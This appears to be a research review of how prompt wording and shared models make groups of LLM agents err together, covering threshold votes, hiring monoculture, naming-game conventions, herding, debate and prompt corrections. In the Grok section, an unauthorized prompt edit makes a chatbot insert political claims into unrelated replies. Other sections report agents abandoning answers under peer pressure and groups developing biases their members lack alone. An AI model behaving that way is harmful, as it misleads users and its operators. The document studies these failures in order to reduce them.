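In Kohli's comparison, panels of ten human labels on the same sentence pairs were worth about 5.8 independent labels, with a range of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of items. People's errors also overlap, but much less than the models' errors do. The human panels had one more member than the models' panel, which accounts for little of the difference.

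### How much of the overlap comes from the prompt

These studies show that agents can make the same error for reasons unrelated to wording. A question may be misleading, or the models may have learned the same falsehood from the same text. Kohli reworded the prompt to test whether it was responsible, and the effective number barely changed, from 2.18 to 2.17. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors more alike and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

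But all nine models received the same new wording, which could have replaced a shared error caused by the old wording with another. The result therefore shows that the overlap wasn't specific to one prompt, but it doesn't show whether giving each model a different prompt would have reduced the overlap.

Hossain and colleagues varied the prompt within a group of ten small judge models. Half chose between two responses directly, and the other half rated each response before comparing them. On the main set of questions, judges with the same style of prompt were no more correlated than judges with different styles. Mixing prompt styles may therefore do little to reduce shared error on tasks like this one, because most of that error has other sources. However, the two styles differed in procedure, and neither emphasized a reason to prefer one response, whereas each wording of the threshold vote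 emphasized a reason to prefer one option.

### Agents told to match or to differ

When agents' choices affect one another, similarity can help or hurt. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by giving 16 models and 301 people 12 open requests, such as naming a city or a color. Some only had to give a valid answer, others had to match an unseen partner's answer, and the rest had to avoid matching it. Each model answered each request 50 times in separate sessions, and the table shows how often two answers agreed.

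| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to what each task required. They agreed more when told to match and less when told to differ, and in the last task their written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer. But copies of the same model that reason toward an obscure city are likely to choose the same one. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ. Ballestero and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where two users send the same message to the same model with no randomness, both always get the same answer, so they can't succeed at differing.

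Raising the temperature or pairing different models made the models better at giving different answers and worse at giving the same answer. No setting was best for both tasks, so an operator has to know which kind of task the agents face before deciding whether their similarity is a problem.

Similar choices do harm in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. If all 20 used one model and got the same ranking, it would be 75%, because the same quarter would get every interview. Some of those left out may be poorly qualified, so the 20% isn't purely error. But an applicant whom one model underrates is more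 likely to be underrated by the others too.

### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

A shared prompt can spread an error through a whole service within hours. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

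xAI explained the incident in a statement on May 16. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. on the 14th there had been "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which broke the company's policies. As The Decoder (2025) notes, xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February. IT-Online lists the company's remedies, which included publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review each change.

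A similar failure followed in July. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on July 7 brought back outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours.

Both updates changed the instructions themselves, so neither case is a framing effect. But the cases show that one edit to a prompt can make the same subject turn up in many conversations, even if none influences another, because every reply starts from the edited text.

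They were also easy to notice, since a reply about South African politics looks strange under a question about baseball. An edit that made a moderation agent 5% more likely to remove a borderline post would be much harder to spot, because it would show up only in the overall removal rate.

### Deaths in the threshold vote

In the threshold vote, what happens to each agent depends on how the whole group votes, so a shared leaning affects each agent's outcome as well as the average answer. We can illustrate this by treating the shares in Wang and Zhang's data as the votes of one large group drawn from the same mix of models, with refusals and other unclear replies counted as votes against B.

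If every agent reads the personal-survival wording, 4.3% of the group dies, and if every agent reads the group-survival wording, nobody dies. Giving each wording to half the group causes more deaths than either, because B gets 36.5% of the vote and loses, and everyone who voted for it dies. About 94% of the dead had read the group-survival wording and would have survived if everyone else had read it too.

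| Agents reading the group-survival wording | Agents choosing B | Agents who die |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 25% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 70% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 75% | 52.7% | 0% |
| 100% | 68.8% | 0% |

B wins only if about 71% of the group reads the group-survival wording. Below that level, each agent who switches to the "safer" prompt for the group makes the expected number of deaths go up. An operator who introduced the new wording gradually would see nothing but harm until the change was more than two-thirds complete. (Leaving the refusals out of the vote lowers the required share to about 64%, but a half-and-half group still fails.)

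The result also depends on which models are voting. The next table gives the deaths in groups drawn from a single family.

| Family | Deaths, personal-survival wording | Deaths, group-survival wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini | 0% | 37.5% |
| GLM | 4.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT | 8.9% | 0% |
| Qwen | 4.7% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |

For DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM, the group-survival wording leads more agents to choose B but not enough for B to win, so more agents die. In the other eight families, B gets a majority and nobody dies. DeepSeek gave 60 answers per wording, with 21 for B under the group-survival wording and 15 under the other, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. GLM's result depends on how refusals count in the vote. Of its 160 answers to the group-survival wording, 34 made no clear choice, and without them B would win with 59%. For Gemini,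 B would lose with or without such answers.

A model family's framing gap therefore poorly predicts how much harm the wording does in this game. DeepSeek has the smallest gap but loses at least a quarter of its agents under each wording, while Mistral has the largest possible gap but loses none under either, because its agents all switch together. If half the agents in a Mistral group received one wording and half received the other, B would get exactly half the vote. Whether the agents that chose B survived would then depend on the tie rule, which only the personal-survival wording includes.

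Answers with visible reasoning also had a smaller gap, but a group of agents answering this way would do worse under the group-survival wording. Without visible reasoning, B's share rose from 5.4% to 81.1%, enough to save everyone. With visible reasoning, it rose from 0.3% to 25.4%, so a quarter of the group would die. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the two sets of answers come from different mixes of models. But agents that respond less to a wording can be in more danger from it if it moves some of them to B but too few to save everyone.

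### Mixing wordings to estimate and to coordinate

Mixing wordings works much better when the aim is an accurate average. In the insurance example, a template that asked how much of the car was undamaged might lower the typical estimate by $60. If 50 agents used each template, the two wording errors would cancel, leaving only about $20 of noise. The errors cancel completely only when they are equal in size and opposite in direction. If the second template raised estimates by $20 instead, the average would still be $40 too high.

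Suppose 1,000 agents choose at the rates in the vote data, 500 under each wording. If a researcher wants to estimate how often models choose B on average across the two wordings, the mixture removes the 32-point error that comes from using either one alone, and the estimate will typically be within about one point of 36.5%. But if the same answers are binding votes, B loses and about 365 agents die, compared with 43 if all of them had read the personal-survival wording and none if all had read the group-survival wording.

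## Whether isolation makes the bias worse than communication does

Wang and Zhang suspected that framing sways isolated agents more than agents that can talk to one another. Isolated agents have only the prompt to rely on and can't exchange messages to coordinate or revise what they expect of one another. Wang and Zhang introduce this amplification hypothesis as something to test and later state it as a fact. But they collected answers only from isolated agents, so the 64.5-point gap can't be compared with one from communicating agents.

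Wang and Zhang say that the hypothesis predicts a large, statistically significant shift in most model families. They found one, but isolated agents could show the same shift even if communication made framing effects worse or made no difference. They acknowledge that their design leaves out strategies that might emerge through interaction, and suggest interactive simulations as future work.

### A test that could settle the question

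A decisive experiment would give both wordings to isolated agents and to communicating groups, then compare the framing gaps. If isolation makes the bias worse, the gap should be larger among the isolated agents.

Suppose an experiment compares communicating groups with isolated ones, each made up of 25 copies of one model, an odd number that rules out ties. Every agent first answers privately. Agents in the communicating groups then read one another's answers and reasons, while the isolated agents read unrelated text of the same length. Every agent then casts a final vote. The unrelated text lets the experimenter separate the effect of the messages from the effect of a longer prompt or a second attempt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that for one of the four models it tested, unrelated text made choices slightly steadier from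 round to round than a partner's real message did.

The number of groups matters more than the number of agents, because the members of a communicating group may all end up with the same answer. With 100 groups per wording, B's share among communicating agents would have a standard error of up to 5 points, compared with about 1 point at most for the 2,500 isolated agents per wording. The difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.

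The experimenter should also run groups in which half the agents read each wording. When all the agents share one template, none of them has read the information it omits, such as the guarantee that A is safe. In a mixed group, some agents have read it and can tell the others.

### Why the test should also count deaths

Communication could change the framing gap and the number of deaths in opposite directions. The table shows some possibilities for large groups drawn from the same mix of models as the 2026 experiment. The first row uses measured shares, and the others are hypothetical.

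| Effect of communication | Chose B, personal-survival | Chose B, group-survival | Gap | Deaths, personal-survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (isolated agents) | 4.3% | 68.8% | 64.5 points | 4.3% |
| Each group adopts its first majority | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 0% |
| Each group adopts one random member's answer | 4.3% | 68.8% | 64.5 points | 0% |
| A few agents talk others into B | 30% | 68.8% | 38.8 points | 30% |

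Nobody dies under the group-survival wording in any row. If each group adopted its first majority, communication would raise the framing gap to its maximum and save everyone. If a few agents persuaded others to choose B under the personal-survival wording, the gap would shrink while deaths rose about sevenfold. In both cases, an experiment that measured only individual choices would lead to the wrong conclusion about whether communication is more harmful than isolation.

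### Biases that appear only in groups

Some groups of agents develop biases that their members don't show alone. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each chooses a letter from a list of ten, and both gain points if they match and lose points if they don't. An agent's prompt contains a record of its last five games but no mention of a wider group.

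Every group eventually settled on one letter. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first choice, but their groups settled on some letters more often than others.

A simpler version with two letters, M and Q, shows where such a bias can come from. The first choices were about evenly split. After a match, agents almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. A bias toward M appeared in the third game. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time, while agents with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The bias came from how the model responded to earlier games, so testing agents that hadn't played yet couldn't detect it.

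Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may recognize the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked described the game as being against a single opponent. If agents had stuck with their first successful letter, different pairs would have stayed on different letters and the group would never have agreed. The dispute matters less to an operator than the result, because testing single agents would miss the bias whatever its source.

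In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the game to much larger groups, using four models and 11 word pairs. They extracted each model's probability of choosing either word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate the games. Smaller tests that called the models directly gave closely matching results.

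Interaction strengthened, created or reversed the models' preferences. Single Llama agents preferred "Mexican" to "American", and groups of them settled on "Mexican" even more often. Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them favored "African". Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

| Number of GPT-4o agents | Groups settling on "African" |
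|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A thousand isolated agents with no preference would split about evenly between the two words, but a thousand interacting agents all chose the same one every time. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a small group's result may not predict a large group's.

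This is strong evidence that interaction can increase bias, but it concerns preferences between words, and the researchers did not vary the framing of the game. The game also rewards agents for matching, while a content moderator gains nothing by agreeing with other moderators. In addition, each group contained copies of a single model. When the researchers let agents add short explanations, bias still grew with group size, but they have not established whether reversals also occur in that version.

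### Following the herd without a reward

Agents also copy one another when nothing rewards them for it. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, had an agent answer multiple-choice questions, showed it a peer's answer and let it choose again. When the peer gave the answer the agent had ranked second, the agent changed its answer 48% of the time on average. The rates were 61% and 69% on two sets of opinion questions and 9% on a set of science questions. When the peer agreed with the agent, the agent changed its answer only 3% of the time. Following the peer also reduced accuracy on some of the factual sets.

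Agents changed their answers most often when they had little confidence in their first answer and the peer's answer seemed plausible to them. If a shared prompt has already moved most agents to one answer, the undecided ones will mostly receive that answer from their peers, so herding would increase the framing effect.

Discussion does not always produce a collective bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a 2026 paper on tasks such as investment advice, predicts that such a bias emerges only once the agents' tendency to conform passes a critical threshold. In the simulated discussions of *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), groups ended close to where they began, with opinions moving an average of 0.09 points away from the positive extreme of the rating scale. Individual set-ups varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.56.

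### What communication can correct

Communication helps most when agents need to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both choose a risky option, but either can get a smaller, safe payoff alone. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that short, non-binding messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Communication has less to add in the threshold vote, because everyone also survives if they all choose the safe option.

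A binding commitment would do more than a message, because if 51 of 101 agents committed to B, everyone would survive regardless of what the prompt emphasized. Wang and Zhang recommend shared commitments and mutual verification but tested neither.

Discussion could also let a dissenting agent correct the rest. Under the group-survival wording, one agent might work out that A is always safe and tell the others. Cho and colleagues found that agents were most easily persuaded when peers gave reasons, at least on factual questions. But when the prompt presented each peer's answer separately, agents mostly held their position once three or more peers agreed with them. A lone dissenter would therefore struggle to persuade a group that the wording had already swayed.

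*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that debates among three agents usually beat a single agent reasoning step by step. But more rounds of discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy, and having every agent draft an answer before reading the others' raised performance by up to 3.3%. This suggests agents should begin in isolation even when they will talk later.

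Comparing debate with a single agent is a weak test, because several isolated agents can also vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared debate with a majority vote taken before any discussion and found that the vote did as well on seven sets of questions. It models debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present one. On this account, discussion changes individual answers without making the right one more likely on average. If framing worked the same way, discussion would make the members of each group agree more but leave the average framing gap unchanged. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that adding a weaker agent to a debate sometimes gave a worse result than no discussion.

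### Changing the wording inside an interacting group

A few studies vary both the wording and the contact between agents. Lorè and colleagues come closest to a design that would settle the question. Pairs of agents played one of four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. The same payoffs appeared in six settings, including business, social and team versions. Across 19,200 pairs, messages reduced how often agents switched moves between rounds, from 63.8% to 18.9%.

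But steadiness is different from resistance to framing. An agent that always chose one option in the business setting and always chose the other in the team setting would be perfectly steady and have the largest possible framing gap. The study does show that the effect of messages can depend on the setting, since messages made Gemma 2's play in the Stag Hunt steadier in the neutral and business versions and less steady in the social and team versions.

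*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) examines whether communication amplifies the effect of playing in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages generally made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in English and Arabic but less cooperative in Vietnamese, where it had been the most cooperative. Its levels of cooperation in the three languages therefore moved closer together, which is some evidence against amplification. GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all three languages. This evidence is only suggestive, because translating a prompt changes more than reframing it does and the results varied by game.

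*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) tested issues framed in moral, economic or society-wide terms. How much disagreement it took to make an agent switch depended on the framing and on the agent's first answer. Framing can therefore affect how much agents influence one another, as well as what each decides alone.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested rewordings in a game where agents see one another's moves but send no messages. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. The table shows each model's average contribution when playing with copies of itself, at catastrophe risks of 10% and 90%.

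| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | No hint of equal shares | Another rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 21.7 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.7 | 34.7 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 39.7 | 40.0 | 20.6 |

Replacing terms such as "disaster" and "climate account" with neutral wording made little difference except to Grok. But removing two phrases that hinted at an equal split nearly doubled Qwen's contributions, and a different rewording cut Grok's by about 40%. These two models responded to changes in the prompt even though the agents could see one another's moves. The experiment can't show whether they would have shifted more in isolation, although comparing first-round moves, which agents make before seeing anyone else's, would begin to answer this.

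The agents did respond to one another. When the researchers paired a model with scripted partners, the partners' behavior explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for four of the five models. The risk of catastrophe and its interaction with the partners' behavior explained at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would explain half. This supports Wang and Zhang's premise that contact changes decisions, but the changes weren't always sensible. Qwen contributed more when its partners gave nothing, even though the group had no chance of reaching the target.

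Contact also didn't stop copies of a model from making the same mistake. Qwen's agents usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds, and then almost all contributed nothing in the last. Their groups reached the target in only 2% of games, and every group that failed would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its previous move in the last round. Watching one another for nine rounds gave the agents no warning, because the shared habit appeared only when it was too late to respond.

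### What isolation guarantees

No study here compares the framing gap in isolated groups with the gap in communicating ones, so the hypothesis that isolation amplifies the bias remains untested. There is good reason to doubt it as a general rule, because interaction in the naming game produced biases that isolated agents didn't have.

Isolation does prevent one agent's error from spreading to others. If a random draw leads one moderator to a bad decision, the next moderator never sees it. A persistent minority also can't win over the group, as a large enough minority could in the naming game. Isolation also makes a group's behavior easier to predict from tests of single agents. If each agent has a 4.3% chance of choosing B under a given prompt, about 43 in 1,000 will choose it, usually give or take a dozen or so. This kind of prediction fails in the naming game, where agents with no individual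 preference can form a group that is certain to have one.

Isolation doesn't protect agents from errors that come from the shared prompt or from the consequences of one another's choices. In the contribution game, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. These failures usually came from Qwen's final move, when the other five could no longer react. Isolated agents in the threshold vote are in that position throughout, because they can't warn one another or learn of each other's choices in time to change their votes.

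## Correcting for framing in the prompt, and testing the result

An operator can change what each agent reads even when the agents can't communicate. Most of the corrections that researchers have tried make answers more consistent, but answers can become more consistent for reasons that have little to do with better judgment.

### Stating every outcome

A prompt that mentions only the chance of success leaves the agent to infer the chance of failure. In their advice scenarios, Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy they call probability canonicalization, in which the prompt always states both. Whether the user wrote of a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding, the prompt gave the probability of a positive outcome as 60% and the probability of missing it as 40%. For comparison, they also kept the user's wording and added an instruction to work out both probabilities and disregard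 whether the phrasing was positive or negative.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed between wordings | Rise in risk rating under the failure wording |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to disregard the phrasing | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.01 |

Each row covers 1,152 comparisons from three models. The remaining 6.7% is close to the 7.1% of cases in which repeated runs of a single prompt disagreed, because the correction turns both original wordings into the same sentence and the model receives the same prompt twice. The result therefore shows only that models treat identical prompts alike. It doesn't show whether the standard sentence has a bias of its own. That sentence always gives the positive outcome first, and Zhang and colleagues didn't try the reverse order.

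Two users with the same odds now get the same advice, which is an improvement. But when users phrase their questions differently, some of the resulting biases offset one another across an operator's thousands of agents. A standard sentence removes that variety, so any bias it contains affects every agent.

Instructing the model to disregard the phrasing is a harder test, because the two prompts still differed. The instruction removed only about a third of the changes, so it is evidently much less reliable than taking the phrasing out.

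For problems with more than two outcomes, the same idea leads to a table that lists every combination. But a table can't include facts the designer never had, such as how badly a user needs the treatment to succeed, so a model could still give every user the same bad advice. Even a plain description may favor one framing. The benchmark's neutral wording states "the estimated probability of a positive outcome", and Zhang and colleagues treat comparisons with it as secondary because it still names the good outcome.

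### Restating the problem in the opposite wording

DeFrame, a method Lim and colleagues published in February 2026, has the model produce the missing wording itself. The method takes four calls per question.

1. The model answers the question as written.
2. It finds the evaluative phrase in the question and replaces it with its opposite, leaving everything else alone. For example, "Who was acting calm and reasonably?" might become "Who was acting irrationally?"
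3. It reads both questions and writes a one-paragraph guideline for answering them consistently. The guideline must rule out identity traits such as gender or race as reasons, and must fall back on an answer like "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and keeps or revises it.

Lim and colleagues measured the difference between a model's bias under positive wordings and its bias under negative ones. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, DeFrame cut this difference by an average of 92% across eight models of 3 to 14 billion weights. For the smallest Llama model, the difference on questions about disability fell from 41 points to 3.

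BBQ is an unusually easy test for this method. The questions used leave out the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" is always correct, and the third step is an instruction to prefer "unknown" when information is missing. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would show no bias and no difference between wordings. A set of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve an insurance claim, is a harder test because "unknown" isn't an option. Average differences fell there too, but the difference between women and men grew in three of the eight models.

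Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time. The table shows the size of the difference between wordings for Llama 3.1 8B on BBQ.

| Steps used | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| First answer and self-check | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, with the opposite wording | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

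The opposite wording is the distinctive part of the method, and it removed most of the remaining bias for disability but almost none for gender or race. A plain request to check the answer produced most of the reduction for race but increased the bias for gender. Lim and colleagues conclude that only the full method is consistently effective across models. Given these figures, an operator would want to know how much of the benefit remains with two calls instead of four.

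The second step would not work on the threshold vote, because replacing "survive" with "die" changes the rules of the vote. The model would have to write a whole new prompt and infer the missing facts correctly. The third step then needs a standard for deciding between the answers. Lim and colleagues supply one for fairness, which is that identity traits mustn't count. If a model chooses A under one wording and B under the other, it has no comparable standard for deciding between them unless the operator has said how to weigh the voter's life against everyone else's.

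### Giving the agent more to read

An agent that knows more about its options might depend less on how the prompt describes them. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. In November 2026, they ran four scenarios in which 600 people, hectares or other units were at risk. The safe option saved a third of them for certain, and the risky option saved either all or none. Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording. Before choosing, a model could read some of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The limit was two, three or four cards, depending on the condition, and in another condition the model got none.

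The table shows the share choosing the safe option under the gain wording minus the share choosing it under the loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

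Chandramouli and Gernand accepted a gap only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this standard. The wording still clearly affected ten others, and the remaining six were inconclusive.

The gap may have narrowed without the models becoming any less sensitive to wording. Most of the details added on the cards count against the gamble, as Chandramouli and Gernand point out. With cards, every model already chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under the gain wording, so the gap could close only if safe choices rose under the loss wording, and the cards gave the models reasons to choose the safe option. The prompt also changed from one step to two when cards became available, which may explain part of why the gap was smaller with two cards than with none.

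GPT-4o-mini moved the other way. Its safe choices under the loss wording fell from 60% with two cards to 34% with four, even though most of the added details favored the safe option. The study does not explain why. Seeing both wordings did not reliably reduce the framing gap either. Llama 4 Maverick often opened both the benefits card, which describes what each option keeps, and the worst-case card, which describes what each option loses, yet its gap stayed near 30 points.

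Agents that gather their own information may also gather the same information. When limited to three or four cards, each model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. A thousand agents that chose cards this way would share that card's influence as well as the prompt's.

In the same study, 198 students made the four original choices with the same cards. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students decided how many cards to open, and the gain scenarios always came first, so these results can't show that reading the cards helped.

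### Rotating wordings across agents

An operator can write several versions of a prompt and have the software pick one at random for each request, rather than look for a single neutral wording. Mixing wordings can cancel opposite errors when the answers are averaged, but it can be disastrous when the answers are binding votes. Most deployed agents instead decide separate cases, where mixing has a different effect.

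Suppose a strict wording removes 60% of borderline posts and a lenient one removes 40%. Rotating equally between them removes half, so the service no longer leans toward either wording. But the software can now remove one post and keep an identical one because it drew different templates for them. An operator may prefer this random variation to a shared bias, since errors no longer all fall on one side, but the author of the removed post can fairly complain.

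Running every case under both wordings keeps the outcome from depending on which wording a case happens to get. If 400 of 1,000 borderline posts are removed under both wordings, 400 stay up under both, and 200 get different decisions, the operator can send those 200 to a human reviewer. This requires twice as many calls, plus the reviews. Agreement shows that the choice between the two wordings didn't decide the case, but both may still produce the same mistake.

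Rotating templates lets the operator measure the effect of wording during ordinary operation. If 5,000 posts go through each of two wordings and the removal rates are 12% and 15%, the difference has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points and is very unlikely to be chance. With a single template, the operator would see only one of those rates and have nothing to compare it with.

### Shared goals and commitments

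Wang and Zhang recommend a more direct approach for isolated agents. The prompt would state an explicit commitment to a shared goal and include some means of mutual verification. They state in their conclusion that this "can mitigate risk aversion and improve cooperative choice rates", but elsewhere they write only that such mechanisms may help, and leave testing them to future work.

Their proposal might well raise the share choosing B, since a group goal favors B even more plainly than the group-survival wording does. That would be a success if the aim is cooperation, but it wouldn't show that the agents had become less sensitive to wording, because the prompt would work by emphasizing the shared goal. Raising the share without reaching a majority could also be worse than not raising it at all, as with the DeepSeek agents, where more votes for B without a majority meant more deaths.

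A prompt can legitimately include a goal, such as "count every life equally", when the operator has decided on that goal. Adding a cooperative phrase because it produces the preferred answers is a problem if the designer hasn't decided what the agents should do when cooperation fails.

Commitment and verification are harder to provide to an isolated agent through a prompt. If the prompt says that everyone has committed to B, the agent can't check whether that is true. Verification requires either a channel between the agents, which ends their isolation, or a program outside them. For example, software could collect the votes before they take effect and change every vote to A if fewer than half are for B. This would save everyone however the prompt is worded.

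### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

In another approach, which philosophers and psychologists call universalization, the agent judges an action by imagining that everybody takes it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* using GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In one version, the agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the five agents can safely take 10 tons each from a full lake. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

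After most models overfished, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, a warning that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, set at the sustainable limit, "the shared resources will decrease next month." With the warning, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by an average of 29 units.

This is a large effect, but the sentence both prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike and supplies a number that a careful agent would otherwise have to calculate. A fair comparison would give another group the same number without asking them to imagine everyone acting alike, and Piatti and colleagues don't report one. When they asked models in isolation how much to take, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, so many of them may just have needed help with the arithmetic.

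*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025), a partial replication, found similar results. Large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the fishery with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it, though the study ran each setup only three times. If the sentence mainly helps models that can't infer the consequences without it, it should matter less as models improve, and all the models in both studies are now old.

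Neither study shows how the sentence affects isolated agents. GovSim's agents saw one another's catches and talked after each harvest. Among the four strongest models, removing these conversations increased overuse by 22%.

Universalization also gives no answer in the threshold vote, where everyone lives as long as everyone makes the same choice. Asking "What if everyone did this?" rules out overfishing because the lake would end up empty, but it rules out neither option in the vote. The designer has to ask a more exact question, such as what would happen if everyone meant to choose the same option and a few slipped. A group aiming for B can survive stray votes, so this question favors B, and a designer who puts it in the prompt has chosen B for the agents.

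When copies of one model read the same template, imagining that everyone does the same is a rough forecast as well as a moral exercise, because the copies tend to answer alike. An operator might tell a hiring agent that every other application in the pool will go through the same prompt. The operator would have to test whether this improves the agent's decisions.

### The threshold vote as a neutral prompt

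A neutral version of the vote should state all the outcomes, settle ties and abstentions, and give neither option the last word. It might begin like this:

> Every living person must choose Option A or Option B, without knowing how anyone else has chosen. The table shows what happens to each person.

| Share of people choosing B | People who choose A | People who choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half | Live | Die |
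| Half or more | Live | Live |

> If you were one of these people, which option would you choose? Reply with A or B only.

The table supplies the facts that each original wording omits, so nothing depends on inference.

Some emphasis remains, because a table has to put something first. The row with the deaths could come second, the column for B could come first, and the two options could swap letters, which gives eight versions with the same content. A designer who runs all eight and gets similar answers has good evidence that the layout isn't determining the vote.

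The larger decisions concern what the prompt should say, and no layout can make them.

Correcting for framing starts with stating the goal in the prompt, because keeping oneself alive and minimizing deaths can require different votes. If the prompt names no goal, each model supplies its own.

The designer also has to decide what to say about the other voters. An agent told "the others are people" should predict their votes differently from one told "the others are copies of you reading this same prompt." A figure such as "60% chose B in the last vote" nearly determines the choice of an agent that counts all lives equally, so the designer should know that it's true before including it.

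The version above also omits the announcement of everyone's votes, which removes a concern for reputation that some operators might want to keep. Finally, the designer has to decide whether to require an answer of only a letter, as this version does, or let the agent reason from the table first.

A single neutral prompt would provide a reference point. If 30% chose B under it, for instance, the personal-survival wording would have lowered the share by about 26 points and the group-survival wording would have raised it by about 39. Adding the same table to the end of both original prompts would then help separate the effect of the missing facts from the effect of the emphasis.

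### A procedure for testing a prompt

Every correction described here worked for some models or tasks and failed for others, so an operator has to test the exact combination of model, prompt and settings the agents will use.

Testers should decide how large a gap is acceptable before they see the results, because afterward it is easy to find a reason to accept any gap. Chandramouli and Gernand set their 10-point limit after a first batch of 360 runs and before the remaining 11,160. Of the 24 gaps in their main comparison, including those without cards, two were within that limit. None were within 5 points, and six were within 15. The right limit depends on the stakes. Across a million borderline posts, a one-point gap changes 10,000 decisions. In the threshold vote, the size of the gap alone is a poor criterion, since a move from 49% to 51% matters more than one from 60% to 90%.

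A strict limit also requires many runs. If about half the answers go each way, an operator needs nearly 200 runs per wording to keep the whole confidence interval within 10 points of zero, even when the observed gap is zero. A limit of 2 points requires about 4,800 runs per wording.

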